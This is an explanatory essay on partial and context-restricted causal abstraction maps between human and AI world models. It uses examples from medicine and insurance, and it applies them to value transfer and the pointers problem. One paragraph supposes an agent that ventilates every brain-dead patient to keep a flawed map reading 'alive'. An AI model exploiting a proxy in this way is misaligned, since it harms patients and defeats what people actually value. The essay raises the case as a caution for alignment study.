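# Partial and context-restricted correspondences between human and AI world models

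## Two world models and the map between them

A world model is an agent's internal description of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict and plan. A person's world model contains trees, illnesses, promises and other people. An AI system may predict the same events with a finer set of variables, which may not include the things people care about. Getting such a system to act on human values therefore requires a translation from the states of its world model into human concepts. This correspondence may be partial, holding only for some concepts or only in ordinary circumstances. A partial correspondence raises the questions of where it holds, whether it can be combined with others into a full one, and what anyone can conclude about value in states that none of them covers.

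### World models, human and artificial

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Under this definition, a world model can leave things out, and two models of the same environment can differ in their level of abstraction without either being wrong.

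Many AI systems have no component that an engineer would label a world model, but they may still have learned one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent must have learned a world model if it can reliably reach a wide enough variety of multi-step goals. In their proof, an algorithm gives the agent goals of the form "bring about this or that", where the two options exclude each other, and the agent's first move shows which option it is more likely to achieve. From enough of these choices, the algorithm estimates the probabilities with which the environment moves from state to state. At a fixed failure rate, the bound on the error in these estimates shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps in the goals. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely. *General Agents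 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random, though randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

This result has two gaps that matter for translation. First, an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still have learned little about rare transitions, because the bound allows a large relative error where the true probability is small. Second, the theorem concerns only prediction, so it leaves open which concepts, if any, organize the predictions inside the system, and whether a person would recognize them.

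### Structural causal models and interventions

Comparing two world models precisely requires writing both in the same form, usually as structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that define how they depend on their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and 0 otherwise. If the meat is on the grill, it cooks to the level of the flame. Gas level, flame and cooking are endogenous variables because the equations determine their values. The knob setting, the gas connection, the igniter and whether the meat is on the grill are exogenous variables because their values come from outside the model.

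An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces a variable's usual equation with a value set from outside. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob stands at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The flame is then 3 and the meat comes out well done. The intervention do(Flame = 1), perhaps carried out by burning some other fuel in the grill, makes the meat come out rare but leaves the gas level at 3, because the change travels only to the effects of the flame, not to its causes. Someone who saw a low flame might infer that the knob had been turned down, but someone who had set the flame low could not. Two models can make the same predictions about everything an observer would see and different ones about what happens when somebody acts, so a comparison of models meant for planning has to include interventions.

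The flame also needs oxygen, but the grill model has no variable for it. The encyclopedia's convention is that omitted variables have whatever values make the equations correct. So even this small model holds only within a context. A context is a fixed setting of some variables, or a regime, within which a claim is made.

### The abstraction map and its consistency test

An abstraction map is a function that computes human-level variables from the AI's finer states. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example that doesn't involve AI. A detailed model of a referendum has 99 voters and two advertisements that the campaign may air. A coarser model has three blocs of 33 voters and a variable for which side wins. Voters in the same bloc respond to the advertisements in the same way. The map adds up the votes in each bloc and uses the total to determine which side won.

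Any function from detailed states to coarse ones would count as a map so far, including a useless one. What makes a map good is that it respects cause and effect. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, supplied the first form of the test, which they called an exact transformation. There are two routes from an action in the detailed model to a result in the coarse one. Along one route, the campaign airs an advertisement, 99 people vote, and someone adds up the blocs. Along the other, one airs the advertisement in the coarse model and lets that model produce the bloc totals directly. The map passes if both routes end in the same place. (With chance in the model, the routes must yield the same probabilities over results.)

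In symbols, for the deterministic case and with the three maps that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, distinguish, the condition is

$$\tau\big(F_i(u)\big) \;=\; C_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(u)\big)$$

*F* is the AI's fine model and *C* is the human's coarse one. The starting conditions *u* are a setting of the exogenous variables of *F*, and *i* is an intervention on *F*, possibly the empty one that changes nothing. On the left, *F<sub>i</sub>(u)* is the complete state that the fine model reaches from *u* under *i*, and the abstraction map τ turns that state into human-level variables. On the right, δ translates the starting conditions into the coarse model's terms, and ω does the same for the intervention. *C<sub>ω(i)</sub>(δ(u))* is the state that the coarse model then reaches by its own equations. Intervening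 and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening, for every *u* and every *i* under test. Where the results differ, *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) and related work call the size of the mismatch the abstraction error.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction", but note that the field has no consensus on which of several closely related definitions built around it suits which situation. These definitions differ largely in which interventions count as "under test". The referendum example permits interventions only on the advertisements. Forcing the third voter alone to vote yes would have no clear counterpart in the bloc model, because the bloc's total would still depend on 32 other people. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such interventions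 as only partial interventions on a high-level variable.

The test is also easy to cheat if the modeller can choose its scope. Beckers and Halpern take two unrelated models, allow only the empty intervention, and consider a single starting condition for each. They then map every state of the first model to the one state that the second actually reaches. Both routes agree, but the "abstraction" is worthless. To rule out such cases, they require that the equation hold for all starting conditions, that the map be able to produce every state of the coarse model, and that the translation of interventions follow from τ instead of being chosen separately. The modeller still chooses which interventions to allow, so a claim that a map is consistent is incomplete unless it lists the interventions and conditions for which it holds.

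### Why values need a map

Human values require a map between the two world models because their inputs are variables in the human's model. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* models a person as an agent who maximizes expected utility, where a utility function assigns a number to each state of the person's world model according to how good it is. Most variables in that model are latent, meaning that the person infers them rather than observing them directly. A tree is a latent variable because the eye receives only light, from which the person infers the tree. A stranger's happiness is also latent. On Wentworth's account, human utility is a function of these latent variables.

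What people want depends on the true state of the variables in their world models, not on anyone's estimates of them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, people will not rank it lower for that, and a system that learns from the rankings may conclude that people mainly want mass killings kept out of the news. People want others to *be* happy, so the AI should aim at the variable itself. This requires the variable to correspond to something outside the person's head. Somebody may care about the happiness of ghosts, and there may be nothing in the world, or in the AI's model of it, that corresponds to that concern.

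Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and what "correspond" means. The difficulty has the form of a dilemma. An AI that plans with the human's model may predict badly, because that model may be wrong. An AI that plans with its own may predict well and have nothing to feed into the utility function. An abstraction map is one way out. If *U* is the human utility function and *s* a state of the AI's model, the AI can evaluate *U*(τ(*s*)): read off the human variables, then apply the human's values to them. This is value transfer, and it can be no better than the map it relies on. (The predicament also arises within a single agent that replaces its own model, which de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*,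 named an ontological crisis.)

Wentworth is fairly hopeful that a map exists for concepts like "tree", which picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so that even an alien with a very different world model could recognize it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which is why people could keep their values while theories of physics changed. They also warn that models at different levels do not match perfectly and may contain serious contradictions.

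Present-day language models seem to have solved the problem for ordinary cases, since they evidently know what people mean by ordinary words. But they learn from human text how people use a word, and usage does not settle what the word should refer to in cases where people have never had to apply it or apply it in conflicting ways. Even where a map lets a system know what someone means, it does not make the system act on that knowledge.

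### An example: alive, heartbeat and brain

The word "alive" became harder to apply when medicine made a new bodily state possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* recounts that severe destruction of the brain used to stop the breathing and then the heart, and prolonged failure of the heart and lungs destroyed the brain. People could therefore treat the two kinds of failure as inseparable. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep the heart and lungs going after a brain injury that would once have stopped them, and in 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The two standards can still give different results. Jahi McMath was legally dead in California from 2013 on neurological grounds, and was declared dead again in New Jersey in 2018 on circulatory and respiratory grounds.

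A toy version of this case has two small models. Every variable is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

| | Variable | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI's model | B, brain function | exogenous |
| | V, ventilator running | exogenous |
| | H, heartbeat | H = B or V |
| | P, recovery possible | P = B and H |
| Human's model | L, alive | exogenous |
| | M, recovery possible | M = L |

The human's model has a single law, M = L, meaning that recovery is possible (M) if and only if the person is alive (L). For a healthy person, M counts as true. Both candidate maps determine M from P, but map 1 determines L from the heartbeat H, while map 2 determines it from brain function B.

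For models this small, the consistency test reduces to a single check. A map assigns values to L and M at each state that the AI's model can reach, with or without an intervention. The human's model computes M from L by its law, M = L, so a map passes at a state exactly when the values it assigns to L and M there are equal. With brain function and no ventilator, for example, B = 1 and V = 0 give H = 1 and P = 1; both maps then assign L = 1 and M = 1, so both pass. The two maps pass at different sets of states, and map 1 fails for a ventilated patient without brain function.

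This check is weaker than the full equation in one respect. It treats any change in L as if someone had set L directly, because the human's model has no equation for where life comes from. It also assumes that nobody sets P directly, since that would amount to do(M = m), and an intervention on M suspends the law under test.

This example greatly simplifies the medicine. A ventilator moves air but does not make a heart beat, brain function comes in degrees and in parts, and recovery depends on far more than two variables. Neither map settles what death is. Philosophers and physicians still dispute whether the neurological standard is correct, and what "irreversible" should mean when a machine could restart the circulation but nobody will use it. The example depends only on the fact that two features that used to occur together can now occur separately.

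### Three ways for a map to be partial

A map can be partial by variable, covering some of the variables in the two models and leaving others unmapped. A map that reads M from P but doesn't cover L is partial in this way. Maps routinely omit variables on the AI's side. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses one standard definition, the α-abstraction, which begins by selecting a subset of relevant low-level variables, and both maps in the example ignore V.

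The correspondence can hold only in some contexts. Map 1 passes whenever V is fixed at 0 and the heart follows its usual equation, which are roughly the conditions under which people formed the concept. Pîslar and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network. No single simple causal model was faithful for all inputs, so they assigned different models to different inputs.

A map can also be partial because it is accurate only for some range of states. For example, another map from Beckers and Halpern computes an object's potential energy as 9.81 × mass × height. The result is accurate near the ground but too high at the altitude of a satellite, because gravity weakens with distance.

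Strictly speaking, the last two kinds overlap, because a context also picks out a set of states. They differ in what a user of the map has to know. The user can respect a limit of context by checking a few named variables, such as whether a ventilator is running. A limit of range may have no such variable. For example, the error in the energy formula grows smoothly with height, so there is no height at which the map visibly stops working.

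## Where a map holds: states, interventions and environments

A map can pass the consistency test for some starting conditions and interventions and fail it for others, so its validity region is a set of pairs. With *u* for the starting conditions, or background setting, and *i* for one of the allowed interventions, the map τ is valid on

$$R_\tau=\big\{(u,i)\;:\;\tau\big(F_i(u)\big)=C_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(u)\big)\big\}$$

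A claim that the map holds also specifies a range of environments. An environment is a probability distribution over background settings, so an intensive care ward and a village in 1800 are different environments for the same kind of body. The claim is correct if every environment in the range assigns zero probability to settings whose pairs fall outside *R<sub>τ</sub>* under some allowed intervention. A state of the AI's model lies inside the region when the system reaches it from a pair in *R<sub>τ</sub>*.

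### Maps 1 and 2 over four states

For the ventilated patient, the test result depends only on brain function B and heartbeat H. Map 1 uses H to determine L, and map 2 uses B. A map passes where L = M.

| (B, H) | How the state arises | M | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | brain function, heart left alone | 1 | L = 1, passes | L = 1, passes |
| (0, 0) | no brain function, no ventilator | 0 | L = 0, passes | L = 0, passes |
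| (0, 1) | no brain function, ventilator on, or do(H = 1) | 0 | L = 1, fails | L = 0, passes |
| (1, 0) | brain function and do(H = 0) | 0 | L = 0, passes | L = 1, fails |

The definition has to include background settings because map 1 can pass or fail with no intervention. For a patient without brain function, map 1 passes when the ventilator is off and fails when it is on. The definition also has to include interventions because they can change whether a map holds for the same patient. A patient with brain function and no ventilator is inside map 2's region until somebody stops the heart. Combining the four settings of B and V with three options for the heart (leave it alone, do(H = 0), do(H = 1)) gives twelve pairs. Map 1 passes on nine of them and map 2 on ten.

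Where there are no ventilators and nobody intervenes, H always equals B, so only the states (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The two maps agree on both states, so patient records from such a place would not distinguish the maps, however many there were. The intervention do(H = 0) on a patient with brain function does distinguish them, because map 1 then gives L = 0 and map 2 gives L = 1.

Environments matter once the test compares probabilities instead of single cases. Suppose nobody has a ventilator and half of the patients have brain function, so the human's model predicts that half are alive. A perverse map that sets L = 1 − B and M = 1 − P marks every living patient as dead and every dead one as alive. Yet half of its readings are still "alive" and L always equals M, so the distribution is exactly the one the human's model predicts. The map fails in a second environment, where 90% of patients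 have brain function, because the human's model predicts that 90% are alive and the map reports 10%. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, found the same weakness in exact transformations generally. One can often shuffle equally probable values that a map assigns and still pass the test.

### One environment, every environment or a chosen set

In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras divide a causal model into its equations and its environment, and then classify abstractions by the environments in which the map has to pass. Their condition, in the notation used here, is

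$$\tau_{\#}\big(F_{i\#}(\rho^{\ell})\big)\;=\;C_{\omega(i)\#}(\rho^{h})$$

Here ρ<sup>ℓ</sup> is an environment of the fine model and ρ<sup>h</sup> is an environment of the coarse model. The # extends a function from single settings to distributions, so *F<sub>i#</sub>*(ρ<sup>ℓ</sup>) is the distribution over fine states under intervention *i* when background settings follow ρ<sup>ℓ</sup>. The equation must hold for every allowed intervention and every pair of environments in a chosen set.

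If the set contains a single pair, the result is an exact abstraction as Rubenstein and colleagues defined it. Lorenz and Tull describe this as perhaps the earliest and weakest notion in the field. Its environment is fixed but usually unstated, which is why the definition allows the perverse map.

A uniform abstraction has to work in all environments. Beckers and Halpern require that for every distribution over the fine model's background settings there be some distribution for the coarse model that makes the map exact. One permitted distribution puts all its probability on a single setting, so a uniform abstraction has to work in each setting separately, and it relates the equations of the two models regardless of how often each setting occurs. If one uniform abstraction leads from a fine model to an intermediate one and another leads from there to a coarse one, their composition is also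 uniform. However, a map that fails in even one setting is not uniform. Map 1 served well for centuries, but it is not uniform even under passive observation, because some environments contain ventilators. Felekis and colleagues add that nobody could learn a uniform abstraction from data, because the data would have to come from infinitely many environments.

Their own proposal lies between the two, with a set of environments that someone considers plausible or relevant. Read literally, their definition is too strict, because it pairs every fine environment in the set with every coarse one, even though the left side of the equation does not depend on the coarse environment. A ward where 90% of patients have brain function would have to match both a human model with 90% of patients alive and one with 50% alive. Beckers and Halpern's version is too lenient, because it lets the coarse environment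 be chosen afterwards to fit, which would still allow the perverse map. The sensible requirement is to fix the translation δ in advance and pair each fine environment with its own counterpart.

The uniform notion also faces a principled objection. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) develops a framework whose basic objects are probabilities and rules for how interventions change them, rather than equations. In that framework, it makes no sense to define a transformation independently of the probabilities. This matters for AI systems whose world models researchers can recover only as transition probabilities, as in the proof by Richens and colleagues. For such a model, a map tied to stated environments may be the only kind possible.

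### Guarding against environments near the observed one

Data usually come from only one environment, so Felekis and colleagues build the set around it. They measure the distance between two environments by how far probability would have to move to turn the first into the second (the 2-Wasserstein distance). The set contains every environment within a radius ε of the observed one. A radius of zero gives approximately an exact abstraction, and as the radius grows without limit, the requirement approaches the uniform one.

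Their error measure starts from the abstraction error for one pair of environments and one intervention. One then combines these errors over interventions and over environments, by averaging or by taking the worst. For training, they average over interventions and take the worst environment in the set:

$$\min_{\tau}\;\sup_{\rho\,\in\,\mathbb{B}_{\epsilon}(\hat\rho)}\;\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[e_\tau(\rho,i)\big]$$

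Here ρ̂ is the observed pair of environments, 𝔹<sub>ε</sub>(ρ̂) is the set around it, and *e<sub>τ</sub>* is the error. The algorithm alternates between an adversary step, which shifts the background noise within this set to maximize the error, and a map step, which changes the map (always a matrix here) to reduce it. The adversary can shift the two models' noise independently, so training uses the same over-strict pairing and is more pessimistic than necessary.

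Two theorems support this. The first gives a radius large enough to contain the true environment with a chosen probability, given the sample size. For a model with *d* > 2 variables, that radius shrinks only as the sample size to the power −1/*d*, so halving it for a six-variable model takes 64 times as much data. The second theorem gives an upper bound on the worst error within the set. This bound rises with the misfit on the observed data, the two budgets, and how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs.

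The experiments trained maps on five tasks and then added random noise to the test data. The tasks were a smoking model with three variables reduced to two, a lung cancer simulation with six variables reduced to three (in a linear and a nonlinear version), measurements from battery manufacturing, and coloured images of digits reduced to a 64-number code. The table gives the average error on clean data and then on fully noisy data. The tasks use different error scales, so errors can be compared only within a row.

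| Task | Radius zero | Radius from the theorem | Best radius tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.25 / 6.74 | 2.67 / 11.28 | 1.74 / 2.37 |
| Lung cancer, linear | 5.45 / 64.7 | 5.86 / 61.9 | 6.81 / 23.0 |
| Lung cancer, nonlinear | 16.4 / 877 | 16.0 / 808 | 8.98 / 122 |
| Batteries | 93.5 / 320 | 84.0 / 297 | 77.8 / 268 |
| Coloured digits | 87.6 / 22,207 | 69.8 / 215 | 20.1 / 48.2 |

With the best radius, guarding greatly reduces the error under noise, except on the battery data, where the gain is smaller than the spread between runs. In the two linear simulations, it reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data. In the middle column, the radius from the theorem does worse than no guarding on the smoking task, with and without noise, and barely helps on the linear lung cancer task. I think this is most likely because the theorem addresses a different question.

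The theorem's radius covers the gap between a sample and the environment that produced it, but the noise simulated a new environment. The arrival of ventilators also brought a new environment, and nobody could have worked out how large a radius to allow for it from earlier patient records, however many they had. The best radius is the one that performed best in these tests, and someone who has never seen the new environment cannot choose it that way.

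Guarding a map against new environments may also do little to correct a wrong translation of interventions. Felekis and colleagues deliberately matched some fine-grained interventions with the wrong coarse ones. On the linear lung cancer task, the best guarded map then had an error of 304.1, against 305.5 without guarding. On the nonlinear version, guarding reduced the error from 18.7 to 9.1.

### How much error to allow

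Few maps pass exactly, so in practice a validity region is the set of pairs where the error stays below some threshold, and its size depends on that threshold. For example, the error of the potential energy formula, as a share of the true value, equals the height divided by the Earth's radius of about 6,370 km. With a threshold of 0.1%, the formula holds up to about 6.4 km. With a threshold of 1%, it holds up to 64 km, and with 10%, up to 637 km, which includes the orbit of the International Space Station.

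Whether the threshold applies to the average error or the worst error matters just as much. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* makes the cautious choice and measures the distance between the two routes for the worst intervention and the worst background setting, using a climate model as an example. Later work on learning maps from data has often averaged over interventions instead, so that interventions people are more likely to carry out can count for more. Suppose that map 1 fails only for 2 patients in a ward of 1,000, both on ventilators without brain function. If each failure scores 1 and each pass scores 0, the map's average error is 0.002 and its worst error is 1. A limit of 0.01 on the average error lets the map cover the whole ward, while the same limit on the worst error excludes those two patients, however rare they are.

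An average is a fair guide only if states turn up in use about as often as they did during measurement. An agent that acts on the map's readings can break that condition. If it aims to keep L = 1 for as many patients as possible and takes L from map 1, it has a reason to ventilate everyone whose brain has stopped functioning, and the rare failure becomes common. For a map that will steer decisions, the worst case over the states the agent can bring about is the safer measure. (The errors in the table above are averages over interventions and test samples, so they do not show how bad the worst case was.)

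### How a state leaves the region

A state can leave a validity region without any intervention. A ventilated patient whose brain still functions in the morning is in state (1, 1), where both maps pass. If swelling ends brain function by evening while the ventilator keeps running, the state moves to (0, 1), outside map 1's region. A rocket likewise leaves the region of the energy formula by continuing to climb.

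The definition of the region covers one pass through the equations and does not include time. Using a map for a plan with several steps means checking every state along the way, so a starting point is safe only if the system stays inside the region for the whole plan. The safe starting points may be a much smaller set than the region itself. In the example, a ventilated patient with brain function is a safe starting point for map 1 only over a period in which brain function is sure to last.

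Interventions can move a state further and faster. In the coloured-digit data of Felekis and colleagues, digit and colour usually go together, so a 3 is mostly green. An intervention that sets the digit or the colour breaks this link and produces combinations missing from the passive data. The resulting 64-number codes lay about 15 to 20 units away from their passive counterparts, in a different part of the space. A map fitted only to passive data would not have been tested there.

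### Which actions count as interventions

All of this assumes that everyone knows which intervention an action carries out. In the smoking model of Felekis and colleagues, smoking leads to tar in the lungs, which leads to cancer, and the coarse model leaves out tar. Their list translates both "no smoking" and "no smoking, with tar set to 1" into "no smoking". The coarse model therefore gives the same prediction for both, although the cancer rates would differ.

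Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, study this problem with a stylized model of cholesterol. In their model, the expected heart disease score is twice the LDL cholesterol level, minus the HDL level. A coarse model that includes only total cholesterol, fitted to passive data, predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. But raising the total by 1 through LDL raises the score by 2, and doing so through HDL lowers it by 1. Whether the coarse model is right therefore depends on what counts as an intervention on the total.

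A tempting reply is that neither action was a proper intervention on total cholesterol, since neither had the predicted effect. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this reply makes the model unfalsifiable. If an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model's prediction, then every model that fits the passive data passes every experiment. They also prove that the trap is hard to avoid. Four conditions on a rule for classifying actions each look reasonable:

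- An action whose results match an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies absent from the model's causal graph counts as no intervention.

Only the circular rule can meet all four requirements, at least for actions that change what one observes, so a usable rule has to give up one of them.

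Their counterexample applies this to abstraction. The fine model has one variable, X, which takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and the available actions set X to any of these values. The coarse model has two independent fair coins, Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub>. The map sends 1 to (0, 0), 2 to (0, 1), 3 to (1, 0) and 4 to (1, 1). It is a τ-abstraction, the stricter standard that Beckers and Halpern proposed after criticizing exact transformations, and it matches do(X = 1) with do(Y<sub>1</sub> = 0, Y<sub>2</sub> = 0). Setting X to 1 also guarantees that Y<sub>2</sub> is 0, so under one natural rule the action counts as do(Y<sub>2</sub> = 0). The coarse model predicts that Y<sub>1</sub> is still a fair coin after do(Y<sub>2</sub> = 0), but setting X to 1 always makes Y<sub>1</sub> 0. Under the same rule the fine model is valid for every intervention, so the abstraction turns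 a valid model into an invalid one.

A defender of the standard definition can answer that setting X to 1 means intervening on both coins, not just one, because the abstraction classifies the action that way, and that the prediction is then correct. But the defender needs a reason for this classification other than that it makes the prediction correct. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the fine model can't supply one, because someone must still say which physical actions count as interventions on X, and an even finer model would raise the same question. They allow an exception for artificial neural networks, where setting an activation to a value is unambiguous. This exception covers experiments on the network that holds an AI's world model, but not what the AI does to patients.

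The experiment that separated maps 1 and 2 has the same weakness. Stopping a heart for a few seconds leaves brain function intact and gives (1, 0), where map 2 fails. Stopping it for an hour, with nothing else to move the blood, also ends brain function and gives (0, 0), where both maps pass. Both actions fit the description "set H to 0", so a usable definition of map 2's region must specify which variable changes, how the heart is stopped and for how long.

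## Maps that cover only some of the human's variables

A map may leave out variables from the AI's model, such as the ventilator, or from the human's. A human variable may be missing because nobody has found its counterpart in the AI's model, or because it has none, as with the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's example.

Ignoring an AI variable can make the map inconsistent, because that variable may still affect the ones the map uses. Researchers can check for this error by varying the ignored variable and observing the result. Leaving out a human variable does not cause this inconsistency. A map that gives the correct value of "recovery possible" (M) but does not cover "alive" (L) can pass every test of what it covers. However, it lacks an input needed to compute any utility that depends on L, and further testing of M will not supply that input.

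### Removing a variable from a causal model

To marginalize a variable means to remove it by substitution. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the procedure for a model without feedback loops. The procedure goes through the equations from causes to effects, replacing each unwanted input variable with the right-hand side of that variable's own equation until only wanted and exogenous variables remain as inputs. The equations for the unwanted variables can then be deleted.

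In the patient example, the heartbeat follows H = B or V (brain function or ventilator), and recovery follows P = B and H. Removing H gives

$$P \;=\; B \text{ and } (B \text{ or } V) \;=\; B$$

The ventilator drops out because it affects the heartbeat only when brain function has stopped, and recovery is then impossible anyway. The shorter model gives the right P for every setting of B and V. Xia and Bareinboim prove that this holds generally, including under any intervention on the remaining variables. That is why *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* counts marginalization as an exact transformation. But the shorter model cannot represent the intervention do(H = 0), which makes recovery impossible for a patient with brain function, so H is needed in any model that may be used to reason about stopping hearts.

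Most maps do more than remove variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that any map in which each human variable has its own group of AI variables breaks down into removing variables, merging variables, and merging values. Its example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. One intermediate variable, Y<sub>1</sub>, equals X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub>, or 0 if that is negative. Another, Y<sub>2</sub>, does the same for X<sub>2</sub> − X<sub>1</sub>, and Y<sub>3</sub> is the sum of the inputs. The output Z is half the total of all three. For inputs 5 and 3, they are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. The simplification goes as follows:

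- Removing Y<sub>3</sub> changes the output equation to Z = ½(Y<sub>1</sub> + Y<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub>).
- Merging Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> creates one variable, Y\*, whose value is the pair.
- Merging the values of Y\* leaves only 1 (the first input is at least as large) and 0 (it is smaller). The output is then X<sub>1</sub> if Y\* = 1 and X<sub>2</sub> if Y\* = 0.

The result is what a person would write, a model that compares the numbers and then picks one. The last simplification step is valid only while Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> follow their usual equations. If someone sets Y<sub>1</sub> to 7 while the inputs stay at 5 and 3, the network outputs 7.5, but the simplified model still outputs 5 because it treats Y<sub>1</sub> = 7 and Y<sub>1</sub> = 2 as the same state.

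### Hidden common causes

Removing a variable that affects two others leaves them with a hidden common cause. Brain function (B) affects both the heartbeat (H) and whether recovery is possible (P), and it still does when B is left out of the model. Where there are no ventilators, every patient with a heartbeat can recover and no patient without one can. Someone whose model contains only H and P may therefore conclude that starting a heart is enough to make recovery possible, but do(H = 1) on a patient without brain function leaves P at 0.

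Researchers track these changes with latent projection, a procedure that redraws the causal diagram after variables are removed. Under the rules in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026), an arrow runs from one remaining variable to another if the first affects the second directly or through a chain of removed variables. A two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. It joins two remaining variables if a removed variable affects both through such chains, or if the chains leading to them start from two variables that already had a hidden common cause.

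Two-headed arrows join only pairs of variables, so they cannot show whether three or more variables share a single hidden cause. A single hidden cause can make three fair coins always agree, but three independent hidden causes that each affect only two of the coins cannot. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) therefore adds a symbol for a cause that three or more variables share. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), which allows feedback loops, gives an example where the drawing rules miss a dependence that is present in the simplified equations.

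### The abstract invariance condition

The network that picks the larger number went wrong because two merged states had different effects. The abstract invariance condition rules this out. It requires that whenever a map assigns two fine states the same human-level value, those states have the same effects at the human level. In the notation of Xia and Bareinboim, slightly simplified, if τ(*v*<sub>1</sub>) = τ(*v*<sub>2</sub>), then

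$$\tau_C\big(f_C(v_1,u)\big)\;=\;\tau_C\big(f_C(v_2,u)\big)$$

for every background setting *u* and every human-level variable *C*. Here *f<sub>C</sub>* stands for the equations of the fine variables that make up *C*, and τ<sub>C</sub> is the part of the map that reads *C* from them. Suppose a map reduces 100 votes on a law to their total. If only the first voter's choice decides whether the law passes, the condition fails, because a total of 60 may or may not include that voter.

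A formula can look sensible and still merge cases that have different effects. *Neural Causal Abstractions* has an example in which a map reduces the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish to calories, at 4, 9 and 4 per gram. A dish with 90 grams of carbohydrate and one with 40 grams of fat both count as 360 calories. Merging them is legitimate in a study of body mass only if dishes affect body mass through calories alone. In a linear model, an average can replace many fine-grained causes without loss if each has the same total effect on the outcome.

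When the condition fails, an intervention on the merged variable has no definite result, as with total cholesterol in the previous section. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that setting a total is also ambiguous. It may mean fixing every component and cutting it off from its usual causes, or only enforcing the total while the components still respond to those causes. Even the direction of cause and effect can become unclear. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X<sub>1</sub> affects Y<sub>1</sub>, while Y<sub>2</sub> affects X<sub>2</sub>. Someone who can change only X<sub>1</sub> will find that the average of the Xs affects the average of the Ys, and someone who can change only Y<sub>2</sub> will find the reverse.

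Merging variables can also make something helpful look harmful. Suppose homework raises a child's skill score by 10 points, and music lessons and sport raise it by 1 point each. A child who only does homework gains 10 points, and one who does music and sport gains 2. Going from one activity to two then seems to lower the score by 8 points, although every activity raises it. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) calls such a comparison incongruent, because the total rises while one of its parts falls. In real data on children's activities, the researchers found that some estimates placed at least 30–40% of their weight on incongruent comparisons. Estimates that excluded these comparisons were roughly twice as large.

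### Projected abstractions and the insurance example

Requiring abstract invariance would rule out many useful maps, and the condition is hard to check when nobody knows the fine model. Xia and Bareinboim therefore propose projected abstractions, which allow a map to merge states with different effects. They split the fine variable into the part the map keeps and the part it loses, and treat the lost part as a hidden exogenous variable. An intervention on the human-level variable then represents a random choice among the fine interventions that match it, each weighted by how often it normally occurs given the variable's causes.

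Their example has two insurance companies that sell three plans:

| Plan | Claims approved | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plan 1 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Cheap plan 2 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Expensive plan | 90% | 50% | 50% |

An analyst merges the first two plans into "cheap". At company 1, four out of five cheap plans are the good one, and at company 2 only one in five is. The approval rates for a cheap plan are therefore

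$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

The rate across both companies depends on how the customers are divided between them. It is 0.5 if they are split evenly and 0.596 if 70% are at company 1.

In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan. Once the plans are merged, the company matters even among people with cheap plans, so the coarse diagram needs an arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give similar rules for other cases. For example, if a merged variable has two effects, those effects may gain a hidden common cause. They prove that a coarse model built this way agrees with the fine one on every question that can be asked in coarse terms, as long as "set the plan to cheap" means the lottery.

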